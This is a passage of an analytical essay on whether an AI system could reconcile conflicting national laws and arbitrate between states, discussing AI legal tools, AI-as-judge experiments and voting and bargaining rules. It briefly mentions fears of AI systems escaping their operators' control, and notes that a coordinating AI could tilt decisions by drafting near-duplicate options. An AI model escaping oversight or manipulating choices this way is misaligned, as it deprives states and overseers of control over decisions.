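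Many dangers require less drastic measures. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Rival governments have also begun to worry about the same AI risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Swiss security institute GCSP, lists four shared fears: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It also finds that governments are adopting or considering similar tools, such as tests before release, prompt reporting of incidents, and closer scrutiny of models whose training takes more than roughly 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would establish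 a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

The commentary compares these measures to the early rules of civil aviation and nuclear safety, which also began with narrow, practical steps. The measures are good evidence that fear can produce cooperation without a higher authority. But the American testing scheme is voluntary, and none of the measures would stop a determined state that refused to take part, the case that worries Bostrom most.

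### Laws and treaties that conflict

The world has no general legislature. States make treaties one subject at a time, in different groups and with different experts, so trade law, environmental law and human rights law have each developed their own principles and institutions. Lawyers call this fragmentation. The best-known study of it is *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Koskenniemi (2006), who chaired the study group and wrote the longer companion report, noted that the UN system had more than 50,000 registered treaties. An AI system that reads quickly is appealing because no lawyer could keep them all in mind.

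The Commission concluded that the problems were not altogether new and that lawyers could deal with them using existing techniques. When several rules bear on one issue, lawyers should interpret them as compatible as far as possible. If that fails, the more specific rule usually prevails over the more general one. There are exceptions for a few fundamental norms that no treaty may set aside.

In 1996, for example, the International Court of Justice reconciled a human rights treaty with the law of war without requiring changes to either. The treaty forbids arbitrary killing, even in wartime, while the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. The court held that both apply, but that the law of war, as the more specific body of rules, determines which killings in battle count as arbitrary.

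These techniques would be less help to Norland and Estmark. They work partly because almost all treaties share the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for interpreting treaties and resolving conflicts between them. National constitutions share no such rules, and each is the highest law in its own country. The Commission also declined to rank international institutions, and left that to the institutions themselves. A proponent of an AI arbiter could reasonably claim that it should fill this gap.

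However, the Commission attributed departures from general law to the different aims of people in a plural world, not to technical "mistakes". Environmental lawyers wrote new rules because the old ones did not protect what they cared about. Similarly, Norland may publish accident records because its citizens distrust officials, while Estmark may hide them because it fears spies. An AI could suggest a compromise, but removing the contradiction altogether requires someone to decide which country's aim takes priority.

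Some conflicts, such as mismatched forms and deadlines, are only accidents of drafting. An AI translator could fix these without authority over either state, since both governments would welcome the help.

### Institutions that are slow or blocked

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that most international institutions lack the enforcement power, speed and technical skill to govern AI. It thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly be more politically damaging than coordinating. The difference in spending helps explain why. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion.

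An AI system could plausibly make up some of the shortfall in speed and skill, for instance by testing models that a regulator has no staff to examine. It would not supply the missing enforcement power or remove the political obstacles that Chatham House sees. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has little incentive to bind them by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bessent's announcement suggests that some agreement is possible, but a protocol against terrorists does not require either government to limit itself.

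In the UN Security Council, the veto is usually a bigger problem than delay. Each of the five permanent members can veto any substantive decision. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 between 2015 and 2024 compared with 36 in the previous 25 years.

On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran, though eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Six weeks later, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara that also had eleven votes, the day before the UN mission's mandate there was due to end (The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026)).

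The Iran panel already had a mandate, and the Council voted nine days before it ran out. Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis because the underlying resolution had expired in 2025. China blamed the United States for the impasse, saying it had left the 2015 nuclear deal and attacked Iran during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Faster or better analysis from the panel probably would not have changed either government's vote.

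The great powers would also not have agreed to a Security Council without the veto. In 1945 they declared that they could not be expected to act on decisions "in which they had not concurred". The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without the United States. When smaller states objected to the veto, the American senator Tom Connally tore up his copy of the draft charter to show them that the alternative was no charter. Any amendment to the charter, including one to remove the veto, still requires ratification by all five permanent members.

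The founders of a coordinating AI would face the same choice. Giving the great powers a veto over its decisions would let the gridlock continue, but they might refuse to join without one. Critics of the veto can overlook that it also lets a great power stop what it regards as a dangerous decision without fighting over it.

The World Trade Organization is blocked in a different way. Its Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals in trade disputes because all seven seats are empty and the United States will not agree to fill them. On November 24, 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to begin appointments, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In February, the United States itself appealed to the empty body against a ruling on its tax credits, as Kanth (2026)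 reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Because nobody can hear the appeal, the dispute remains unresolved. Some members have set up their own arbitration for appeals, but it is available only to those who join.

The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. A quicker AI judge would have issued the disputed rulings sooner. It would also have no seats, so a government could not disable it by leaving them vacant. The 132 members might welcome that, but it would give a government that thinks the judges exceeded their powers a reason never to accept an AI judge.

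Better information would probably resolve some deadlocks. Chatham House observes that nations increasingly disagree about basic facts, and two governments that want the same thing might cooperate once a source they both trusted established what happened. A rough test is whether the blocking state would still object if the decision came instantly and nobody disputed the evidence. Norland and Estmark might well stop arguing about the cause of their power cut. Russia would probably still have vetoed the Iran panel, and the United States would still reject the Appellate Body, because they disagree with other states about what these institutions are for. More speed or intelligence does not remove that kind of disagreement, so an AI system would have to persuade the objecting state or overrule it.

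## Can AI read and reconcile the laws of different countries?

AI systems can already do much of the work of reading laws, and officials in Albania and Brussels use them for this. Reconciling laws is harder, because finding a conflict does not settle which law should prevail.

### From two statute books to one proposal

To reconcile the laws of two countries, a system would have to collect the law in force in each, translate it, match legal concepts that differ, detect conflicts and propose a way to remove them. A mistake at any step carries over into the next and may not be visible in the final proposal.

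The system needs court judgments as well as statutes. An official text may still contain a section that a court has struck down, and much constitutional law exists only in judgments. Suppose that last month Norland's highest court narrowed its citizens' constitutional right to see AI accident records. If the system lacks that ruling, it will compare Estmark's secrecy law with the broader right that Norland's citizens had before.

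A mistranslation can create an apparent conflict between laws or hide a real one. If one country's statute says that officials "may" withhold a record that must be disclosed under another country's law, the officials can avoid a conflict by releasing it. If the translation says "must" instead of "may", the system will wrongly report an unavoidable conflict. The opposite error would make an unavoidable conflict look avoidable.

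Even a perfect translation is not enough to reconcile two legal systems that draw their categories differently, as the EU and California do for AI incidents. *A Question for the Commission and the Member States*, a user's post on a European Commission website, suggests a shared "Meta-Concept Layer" for the EU. An AI model would extract common concepts from the laws of 27 member states in 24 languages, and people would store and manage those concepts outside the model. The post presents its technical premises as hypothetical and promises to align meaning without forcing harmonisation. That promise would be hard to keep, because if the layer gave "serious incident" a single meaning and regulators relied on it, companies in some countries would have to report accidents that their own legislature had left out.

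Two laws conflict in the strict sense when the same person cannot obey both. The system has to check that both laws bind the same company, cover the same record and apply at the same time. Suppose Norland and Estmark each have 5,000 provisions on technology and security, which gives the system 25 million pairs to compare. If 100 pairs really conflict, and the system finds 90 of them but raises a false alarm on one harmless pair in 10,000, officials will receive about 2,590 warnings, of which only 3.5 percent are real. The designers can cut the false alarms by comparing only provisions on the same subject or by reporting only the clearest cases, but their choice also determines which real conflicts officials never see.

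The last step is to propose a fix, such as a narrower reading of one law, an exception, a delay, or a rule about whose law applies. A language model can draft any of these in seconds, but it may produce wording that both governments accept only because each reads it differently. The conflict will then come back in the first court case.

### What governments already use

A country that wants to join the EU must adopt and enforce all current EU rules, known as the acquis (European Commission's *Chapters of the acquis*). Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said in 2023 that the country had adopted only 500 of 3,484 EU measures in ten years, according to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026). Late that year, Albania announced that it would use ChatGPT to speed up this work. In Semafor's *Albania to use ChatGPT to speed up getting into the EU*, the head of an AI governance research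 programme warned that officials might "blindly follow" wrong output.

In early 2025 the Albanian government added an AI module to an online platform that more than 1,400 experts on EU integration use every day. Prime Minister Edi Rama wants the technical work finished by 2027 and Albania in the EU by 2030. According to Scan TV's *EU integration is being accelerated by artificial intelligence*, the software translates an EU act, compares it with Albanian law and marks inconsistencies in a table that human experts work from. In the table that the Albanian government published for the EU's AI Act, each EU article has space beside it for its Albanian counterpart and a column headed "Conformity", which takes legal judgment to fill in.

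Scan TV reports that the translations are more than 97 percent accurate, but does not explain what counts as an error. If 3 percent of sentences were wrong, a statute of 300 sentences would contain nine mistakes, which might affect only punctuation or change a legal duty.

In November 2026 the European Commission rated Albania well prepared in company law and found that it had largely carried out the previous year's recommendations, according to Albanian Daily News' *EC Reports Progress in Alignment of Business Legislation* (2026). This does not show that AI was responsible for this progress. In the policy paper *AI and Human Rights* (2025), the Albanian organisations AHC and SCIDEV object that the government began using AI for this work without a clear legal basis or a full risk assessment. Verfassungsblog adds that the prime minister's office supervises the country's AI systems, with no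 supervision by a parliamentary committee.

The Commission has also begun to use AI to assess whether candidates' laws match EU law. Two officials told Politico that staff use GPT@EC, an internal tool launched in 2024, for this purpose, according to the Serbian news report *Evropska komisija koristi veštačku inteligenciju za ubrzanje procesa pristupanja* (2026). Laranjeira (2026), in *Bruxelas usa IA para acelerar adesões à União Europeia*, attributes this to a growing workload and reports that candidate countries urge caution. They have some reason to, because if the Albanian and European tools misread a directive in the same way, the Commission's check would not catch Albania's mistake.

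The EU also wants such tools for its existing members. A draft plan from March 2026 proposed using AI to find inconsistencies in EU law and help governments implement it, with humans still in charge (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU plans to use AI to improve laws*). On April 28 the European Commission adopted a plan for simpler rules, with 12 priority areas for clean-up. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU wants smarter, tech-forward lawmaking. Experts say it's not enough*, doubts that the plan will work, because its timelines are vague and national administrations are understaffed.

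One target is "gold-plating", in which a government adds stricter or wider rules than EU law requires. EU commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said in *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis* that the EU needs to "detect and correct" it. Software could probably detect that a national rule is stricter. Whether the extra strictness is a needless burden or a protection that voters wanted is a political question, and the term "gold-plating" tends to imply that it is a needless burden.

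The United Arab Emirates has gone further in using AI to draft laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to suggest new laws and amendments using AI. The planned system would link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, so that officials could track a law's effects. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. The system would have to handle two levels of law, but a single state has authority over both.

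Albania's task is also easier than a coordinating AI's would be, because Albania has already agreed that EU law prevails and can fix every mismatch by changing its own law. Norland and Estmark have not agreed whose law prevails.

### Tests of AI as a judge

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. They first released the results in January 2025. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and concerned a senior officer who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether he could be guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not "specifically directed" his help towards them.

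In the experiment, each file contained a real ruling by the tribunal's appeals chamber that supported either conviction or reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, a difference meant to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the earlier ruling supported it, and in about three quarters of runs when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference to the model's decisions. The human judges showed no significant tendency to follow the earlier ruling, but they were harder on the unrepentant defendant. When the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40 percent of the time.

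The students decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran conclude that the model was probably a worse judge than the professionals, since few people think that students judge better than professionals. Many of their readers drew the opposite conclusion, because the model had followed the law. The experiment cannot settle this, since the earlier rulings were persuasive, not binding. GPT-4o also did not follow precedent perfectly, and often upheld convictions when the ruling in its file counted against them.

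GPT-4o also worked from a summary, because the trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for it to read in full. Newer models read the full text in eight later tests. The defendant's character affected the result in four of those tests, once in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. Posner and Saran think the summaries had probably removed the subtle cues about him. A system that compared constitutions from summaries could miss an important exception in the same way.

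*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested decisions about whose law applies, a problem closer to that of Norland and Estmark. A woman is badly hurt in a car accident. Kansas law caps her damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000. In half of the cases, the judge is under a Wyoming rule that requires applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge is under a South Dakota standard that requires applying the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The scholars who designed the original experiment took that to mean the state where both people lived.

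| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, was right in all 200 runs. The results suggest that models are becoming more literal in applying the law.

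Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may reflect discretion rather than error. South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state, and the judges seem to have used that freedom to avoid the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. However, Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion, and only about a third of them applied the cap when the rule imposed it on a sympathetic victim. That figure is rough because only a handful of judges saw that version of the case.

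Constitutions contain many standards, such as "reasonable" or "necessary", that courts can interpret to avoid a conflict with another country's law. An AI system that reads them very literally might find more conflicts than a human judge would.

GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A coordinating AI with a similar fixed preference would seem reliable to every country whose law led to the same choice.

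The evidence on international law is thinner. Posner and Saran report that ChatGPT and Meta AI did well when Deeks and Hollis (2025) had them draft treaty provisions and explain customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Dugac and Altwicker (2025) had only moderate success when they asked older models to identify how the European Court of Human Rights had interpreted the law in passages from its judgments. Neither test required a model to settle a dispute between two states.

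Invented citations and unstable answers were serious problems in older models. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that models gave false or nonsensical answers to between 58 and 88 percent of legal queries. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same questions repeatedly, and some models changed their answers on up to half of them. In the car accident case, GPT-5 reached the same result every time, even when Posner and Saran changed its instructions, and they found no invented sources in its opinions.

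But the file contained everything GPT-5 needed, so it did not have to look for sources. When Posner and Saran asked who had written the materials, it several times confidently and wrongly named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The file was also out of date, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the original experiment. Asked whether Kansas had a cap, GPT-5 repeated the information in the file. Its answer was correct for the experiment but would have been bad advice for a lawyer with a client in Kansas.

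### One accident record, two constitutions

Suppose two countries, Norland and Estmark, share a power grid, and the record of an accident on it contains 40 items. Norland's law requires the company responsible to publish 30 of them, and Estmark's requires it to keep 12 secret. A good AI system would first check how far the two lists overlap. If only six items are on both, the company can publish the other 24 without breaking either law. This narrows the dispute to six items without taking a side, which may be the most useful thing the system could do.

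The last six items might describe the flaw that gave the AI system control of the grid. Norland's citizens want to know whether their government ignored the flaw, while Estmark fears that an attacker could exploit it. The system can offer to publish the items, keep them secret, publish them after thirty days or show them to a committee sworn to secrecy.

Someone has to rank openness against security to choose among these options. Even if the system could correctly predict that publication carried exactly a 2 percent risk of an attack, someone would still have to decide whether informing the public justified that risk. Choosing the thirty-day delay also ranks the two, because it puts security first for thirty days and openness first afterwards. If Norland holds an election on day twenty, its citizens will vote without the information.

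### Why interpretation is a power

Legal texts rarely settle every case, so whoever interprets them decides part of what the law requires. *Judge AI* demonstrates this on a small scale. The statute never changed, but GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of the convictions when given one earlier ruling and nearly all of them when given a contradictory ruling from the same appeals chamber. When asked to assess the trial court as a legal scholar rather than as a judge, it followed precedent more closely, and the defendant's character began to affect its decisions. The people who selected a coordinating AI's sources and wrote its instructions would have similar influence over the laws of every country it served, perhaps without noticing.

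A shared AI interpreter would also repeat its mistakes in every country that used it. Human judges disagree with one another, and Posner and Saran think this variety may be a strength that a model cannot reproduce. When one country's court misreads a treaty, courts elsewhere can read it differently and show that another reading works. If every country relied on the same system, courts might never try the alternative.

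An obvious safeguard is to have the system propose and people decide, as in the Commission's draft plan. This removes much of the danger, because a parliament can reject a bad proposal. Posner and Saran suggest something similar for courts, where AI would decide minor disputes that clear rules can settle and human judges could review the results.

The safeguard works only if people check the proposals. Judging by Albania's figures, this seems feasible. The acquis runs to more than 100,000 pages, so if the platform's 1,400 users divided the pages among themselves and spent an hour on each, every user would have about 71 hours of work, or less than two weeks. But some users may not be qualified, and Albania adopted the software to save this labour. A government could test how carefully its experts check by planting known errors in the tables and counting how many they catch.

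But if the system does not flag a conflict, or never offers a particular compromise, experts and officials may not learn that it exists and so cannot correct the omission. Even a system that only makes proposals therefore has some influence over what officials consider. Norland and Estmark could reduce that influence by running separate searches of both statute books, and by requiring several options for each conflict, each with a note of which interest it puts first. Their governments would still have to decide what to do with the six items.

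## How would it decide when countries disagree?

If Norland and Estmark leave the six disputed items in the accident record to an AI system, someone must first give it a rule for combining the two countries' aims. Several respectable rules exist, and they lead to different outcomes from the same facts. Choosing one is a political decision, so it can settle many disputes before they arise.

Suppose each government scores the options by how much it would benefit. Publishing the items after thirty days (option X) is worth 6 to Norland and 4 to Estmark. Publishing them at once (option Y) is worth 9 to Norland and 2 to Estmark. Showing them only to a committee sworn to secrecy (option Z) is worth 3 to Norland and 8 to Estmark. Without a deal, each government tries to enforce its own law on the company, which is worth 2 to Norland and 1 to Estmark.

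### Counting states, people or money

The simplest rule gives every state one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Norland would vote for Y and Estmark for Z, so they would tie. More members would usually break the tie, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population favors large states instead. If Norland has 30 million people and Estmark 10 million, Norland gets Y and wins every later vote between them, so Estmark has little reason to join. Neither rule picks X, the second choice of both countries. The EU combines the two rules by requiring, for most Council decisions, the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population.

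Votes can also depend on money and power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a group of countries that would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would vote on the AI's "alignment targets", the aims its developers try to give it, although the project would not itself be a coordinating AI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15 percent between them. Later investors could buy 23 percent, though only countries could vote. The last 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population.

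Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Setting the AI's alignment targets would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. No coalition could reach two thirds of the votes without the United States, because everyone else together holds at most 48 percent. The nine founders hold 67 percent between them, just enough to set the targets without other votes. A country with a sixth of the world's people would get less than 1 percent from the reserved shares.

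Forethought admits that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and offers the whole plan tentatively. It argues that the likely alternative is a single country making every decision, and that the United States would not join on terms less favourable to itself. The founders of the UN accepted the veto for much the same reason. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from giving other countries a say in a few important decisions.

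### Adding up benefits or dividing the gains

An AI system could ignore votes and choose the option with the greatest total benefit. In the example, Y and Z tie at 11 and X comes last with 10. This rule ignores how that benefit is distributed. The result also depends on the scale each government uses. If Estmark had doubled its numbers by scoring the options out of 20, Z would have won with 19, ahead of 14 for X and 13 for Y. Measuring benefit in money would provide a common unit, but it would favour rich countries, which can pay more for what they want.

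The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, now called Nash bargaining. It measures how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, multiplies the two gains, and picks the option with the largest product.

| Option | Norland | Estmark | Sum | Product of gains, no-deal position (2, 1) | Product of gains, no-deal position (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: publish after thirty days | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
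| Y: publish at once | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 × 1 = 7 | Estmark refuses |
| Z: sworn committee | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

With the original no-deal position of (2, 1), Nash bargaining picks X. Multiplying the two sides' gains favours balance, because a tiny gain for one side keeps the product small. Doubling Estmark's scores would double every product and leave the winner unchanged. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains that Nash derived the rule from a few conditions that a fair settlement should meet. For instance, the order of the parties should not matter, and removing a losing option should not change the result.

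There is also a practical argument for the rule. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), rational negotiators who trade offers back and forth tend towards the settlement the rule selects, while deals in actual negotiation data fall well short of what both sides could have had. An AI system that used the rule might therefore give states roughly what hard bargaining would, while losing less of the possible benefit.

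The rule, however, rewards strength, as hard bargaining does. Suppose Estmark moves the servers that hold the record onto its own territory, which raises its no-deal position from 1 to 3. Estmark now refuses Y, which gives it less than it could get alone, and Nash bargaining picks Z. Norland's benefit falls from 6 to 3, although the accident, the risk of an attack and the public's interest in the record have not changed. Choosing Z was not necessary to keep Estmark in the deal, since X would still have left it better off than no deal. Estmark might even get this result without moving the servers, by convincingly exaggerating its no-deal position, because the result changes once the system's estimate of that position exceeds about 2.7.

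Nash bargaining also gives less to the more cautious side. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two parties divide a pie, and the one that dislikes risk gets a third. An alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, sets each side's gain at the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which gives the cautious party 38 percent. A poor country that badly needs an agreement might do poorly under either rule.

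### When countries expect different things

So far Norland and Estmark have disagreed only about what they want. Countries also disagree about what will happen, and that changes how a shared AI should treat them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) begins with two nations that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. Critch asks which policies for the AI would be efficient, meaning that no other policy would look better to one nation without looking worse to the other, when each judges by its own beliefs.

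If the nations hold the same beliefs, an efficient AI maximises a weighted sum of their benefits, with fixed weights. Critch proved that if their beliefs differ, the AI must use each nation's own beliefs to judge what is good for that nation, and must shift weight over time towards the nation that better predicted what the AI observes.

Suppose Norland and Estmark each start with a weight of 0.5. Norland puts the probability of a second accident on the grid this year at 0.9, and Estmark puts it at 0.3. If the accident happens, the AI multiplies each country's weight by the probability that country gave, which makes 0.45 for Norland and 0.15 for Estmark. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so they become 0.75 and 0.25. If there is no accident, they become 0.125 and 0.875 instead.

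Y and Z tie with equal weights, but with the weights after the accident, Y scores 7.25, X 5.5 and Z 4.25. Norland gets immediate publication because it was right about the grid, even if the accident is no evidence of whether openness matters more than secrecy.

Both countries would sign up for this because the policy works like a bet that each expects to win. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will show it as green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a benefit of 27, more than the 20 each would get from an even split. Similarly, Norland and Estmark each expect, by their own forecasts, to end the year with an average weight of about 0.69, although the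 two weights must add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that both sides know the policy and each other's beliefs, know that the other knows them, and still disagree. Critch told the podcast host Filan (2020) that such common knowledge of a disagreement is very unrealistic, because people who argue long enough usually find that they meant different things by the same words. The theorem also does not specify the starting weights, and Critch points out that an AI that served one nation and ignored the other would be efficient too. He lists other problems a real negotiation would have to solve, including each side's no-deal position and its incentive to misreport its beliefs.

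A confident government might well accept the rule in advance, but it would have trouble keeping to it. After the accident, Estmark would know that it had lost influence and would have a strong reason to leave. Its next government, and citizens who never shared the old government's forecast, would have good grounds to object. A country that gave zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight. Countries with large intelligence services would probably forecast better than poor countries, and so would gradually gain control. A country that ran the AI's sensors could try to make its own predictions come true.

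Critch does not recommend the rule. In the interview with Filan, he said that he expects many bad outcomes from it, and that a policy designed only to win agreement may exploit differences in belief by having people bet against each other without realising it. His result is best read as a warning that negotiators who look for the deal both sides like most on the day they sign may write such a bet into it.

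### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Nobody can easily check a government's claim that an option is worth 8 to it, so a system might ask governments only to rank the options. Rankings create a different problem. Suppose three states must tell a coordinating AI which danger to tackle first.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Pandemics | Cyberattacks | Financial crises |
| State 2 | Cyberattacks | Financial crises | Pandemics |
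| State 3 | Financial crises | Pandemics | Cyberattacks |

Two of the three states put pandemics ahead of cyberattacks, two put cyberattacks ahead of financial crises, and two put financial crises ahead of pandemics, so each danger loses to one of the others. If the states vote on two dangers first and then put the winner against the third, the danger left until last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result, and that might be the AI.

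In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
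- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are at least three options and at least two voters, no procedure meets all five conditions. This is a mathematical theorem, so a superintelligence could not find such a procedure either.

The theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings, but actual disagreements are often more orderly. If the options run from full openness to full secrecy, and every state prefers options closer to its own ideal point, majority voting does not produce cycles. The theorem also covers only procedures that rely on rankings alone. Adding up benefits and Nash bargaining fall outside it because they use the size of each side's gain, but they need numbers that the parties can trust. Arrow thought it seemed "to make no sense" to add one person's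 utility to another's. Some political theorists conclude from the theorem that the will of the people is an illusion, while others reply that demanding all five conditions was a mistake. The designers of a coordinating AI must give up at least one of the conditions or ask for more than rankings, and member states should know which the designers chose.

### The voting rule already inside AI training

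Most developers have already made a choice of this kind, often without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to score answers as they would. If the people disagree, the scores merge their views into a single ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, this ranking is the same as the one a Borda count would give. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

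The Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, which might suit an arbiter between states. But it breaks Arrow's last condition. Suppose three states prefer immediate publication to a 30-day delay and two prefer the delay. Publication wins by 3 points to 2. Then someone adds a 31-day delay, which all five states rank just below the 30-day one. The 30-day delay now wins with 7 points, against 6 for publication and 2 for the new option, although no state has changed its mind.

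Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially natural in language models, which can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. A coordinating AI that drafted its own options could therefore tilt a decision by offering several versions of the same option. They also report that many developers first reduce each set of comparisons to a majority verdict, which turns the method into the Copeland rule, a voting rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Under that rule, immediate publication would win again, since it beats each delay by three states to two. An engineer could switch between the two methods while cleaning data and consider it a technical detail.

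*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this the "hidden ballot" in the training objective. The voters are people whom a company pays or asks to compare answers, and nobody chose them to represent countries. A state that joined a system trained in the usual way would accept their judgments along with any voting rule in the treaty.

Researchers are now trying to choose the rule deliberately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a way to build in objectives other than the sum of benefits, and shows the consequences using people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links a newer training method to maximal lotteries, a rule that picks at random with calculated odds. That rule would give each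 danger in the three-state circle a one-in-three chance. Making the choice of rule visible is progress, but this work does not establish which rule rival governments should accept.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) is more pessimistic. It holds that no single system can be fairly aligned with several parties at once, and points to research on letting different groups set different targets instead. That approach works well when each country can have its own version of a chatbot, but it does not help with the six items, because once Norland publishes them they are no longer secret in Estmark.

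### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

The rules so far take people's wishes as they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should instead act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's "volition" is for box B even though his decision is for box A.

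Some disputes between countries would disappear under this approach. If Estmark wants secrecy only because it does not know that engineers have repaired the flaw, a better-informed Estmark would agree to publish. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where people would still disagree, and to require more agreement to steer the world towards an outcome than to prevent one. He did not mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 percent. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

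The method consults people rather than states, so a constitution would count only as far as people would still want it on reflection. Yudkowsky intended it as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace. He wanted the programmers to have no more say than anyone else, but conceded that their choice of procedure would still have a huge effect. He also wrote that he might abandon the idea within a year.

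Critics doubt that a single answer exists. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that people have deep and lasting disagreements about values, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who puzzles over abstract simulations. Enough education might turn the first into the second, but it would replace his values rather than reveal them. Yudkowsky's safeguard is a partial answer, since an AI that found no agreement would do little, but the disagreement between Norland and Estmark would remain unresolved.

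*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) objects on more political grounds that the method gives idealised wishes precedence over the ones people express. This would matter less if people could check the result, as both sides in an election can by recounting the ballots. *Position* (2026) notes that people can test today whether an AI is accurate and competent, but have nothing to compare its account of humanity's extrapolated wishes against.

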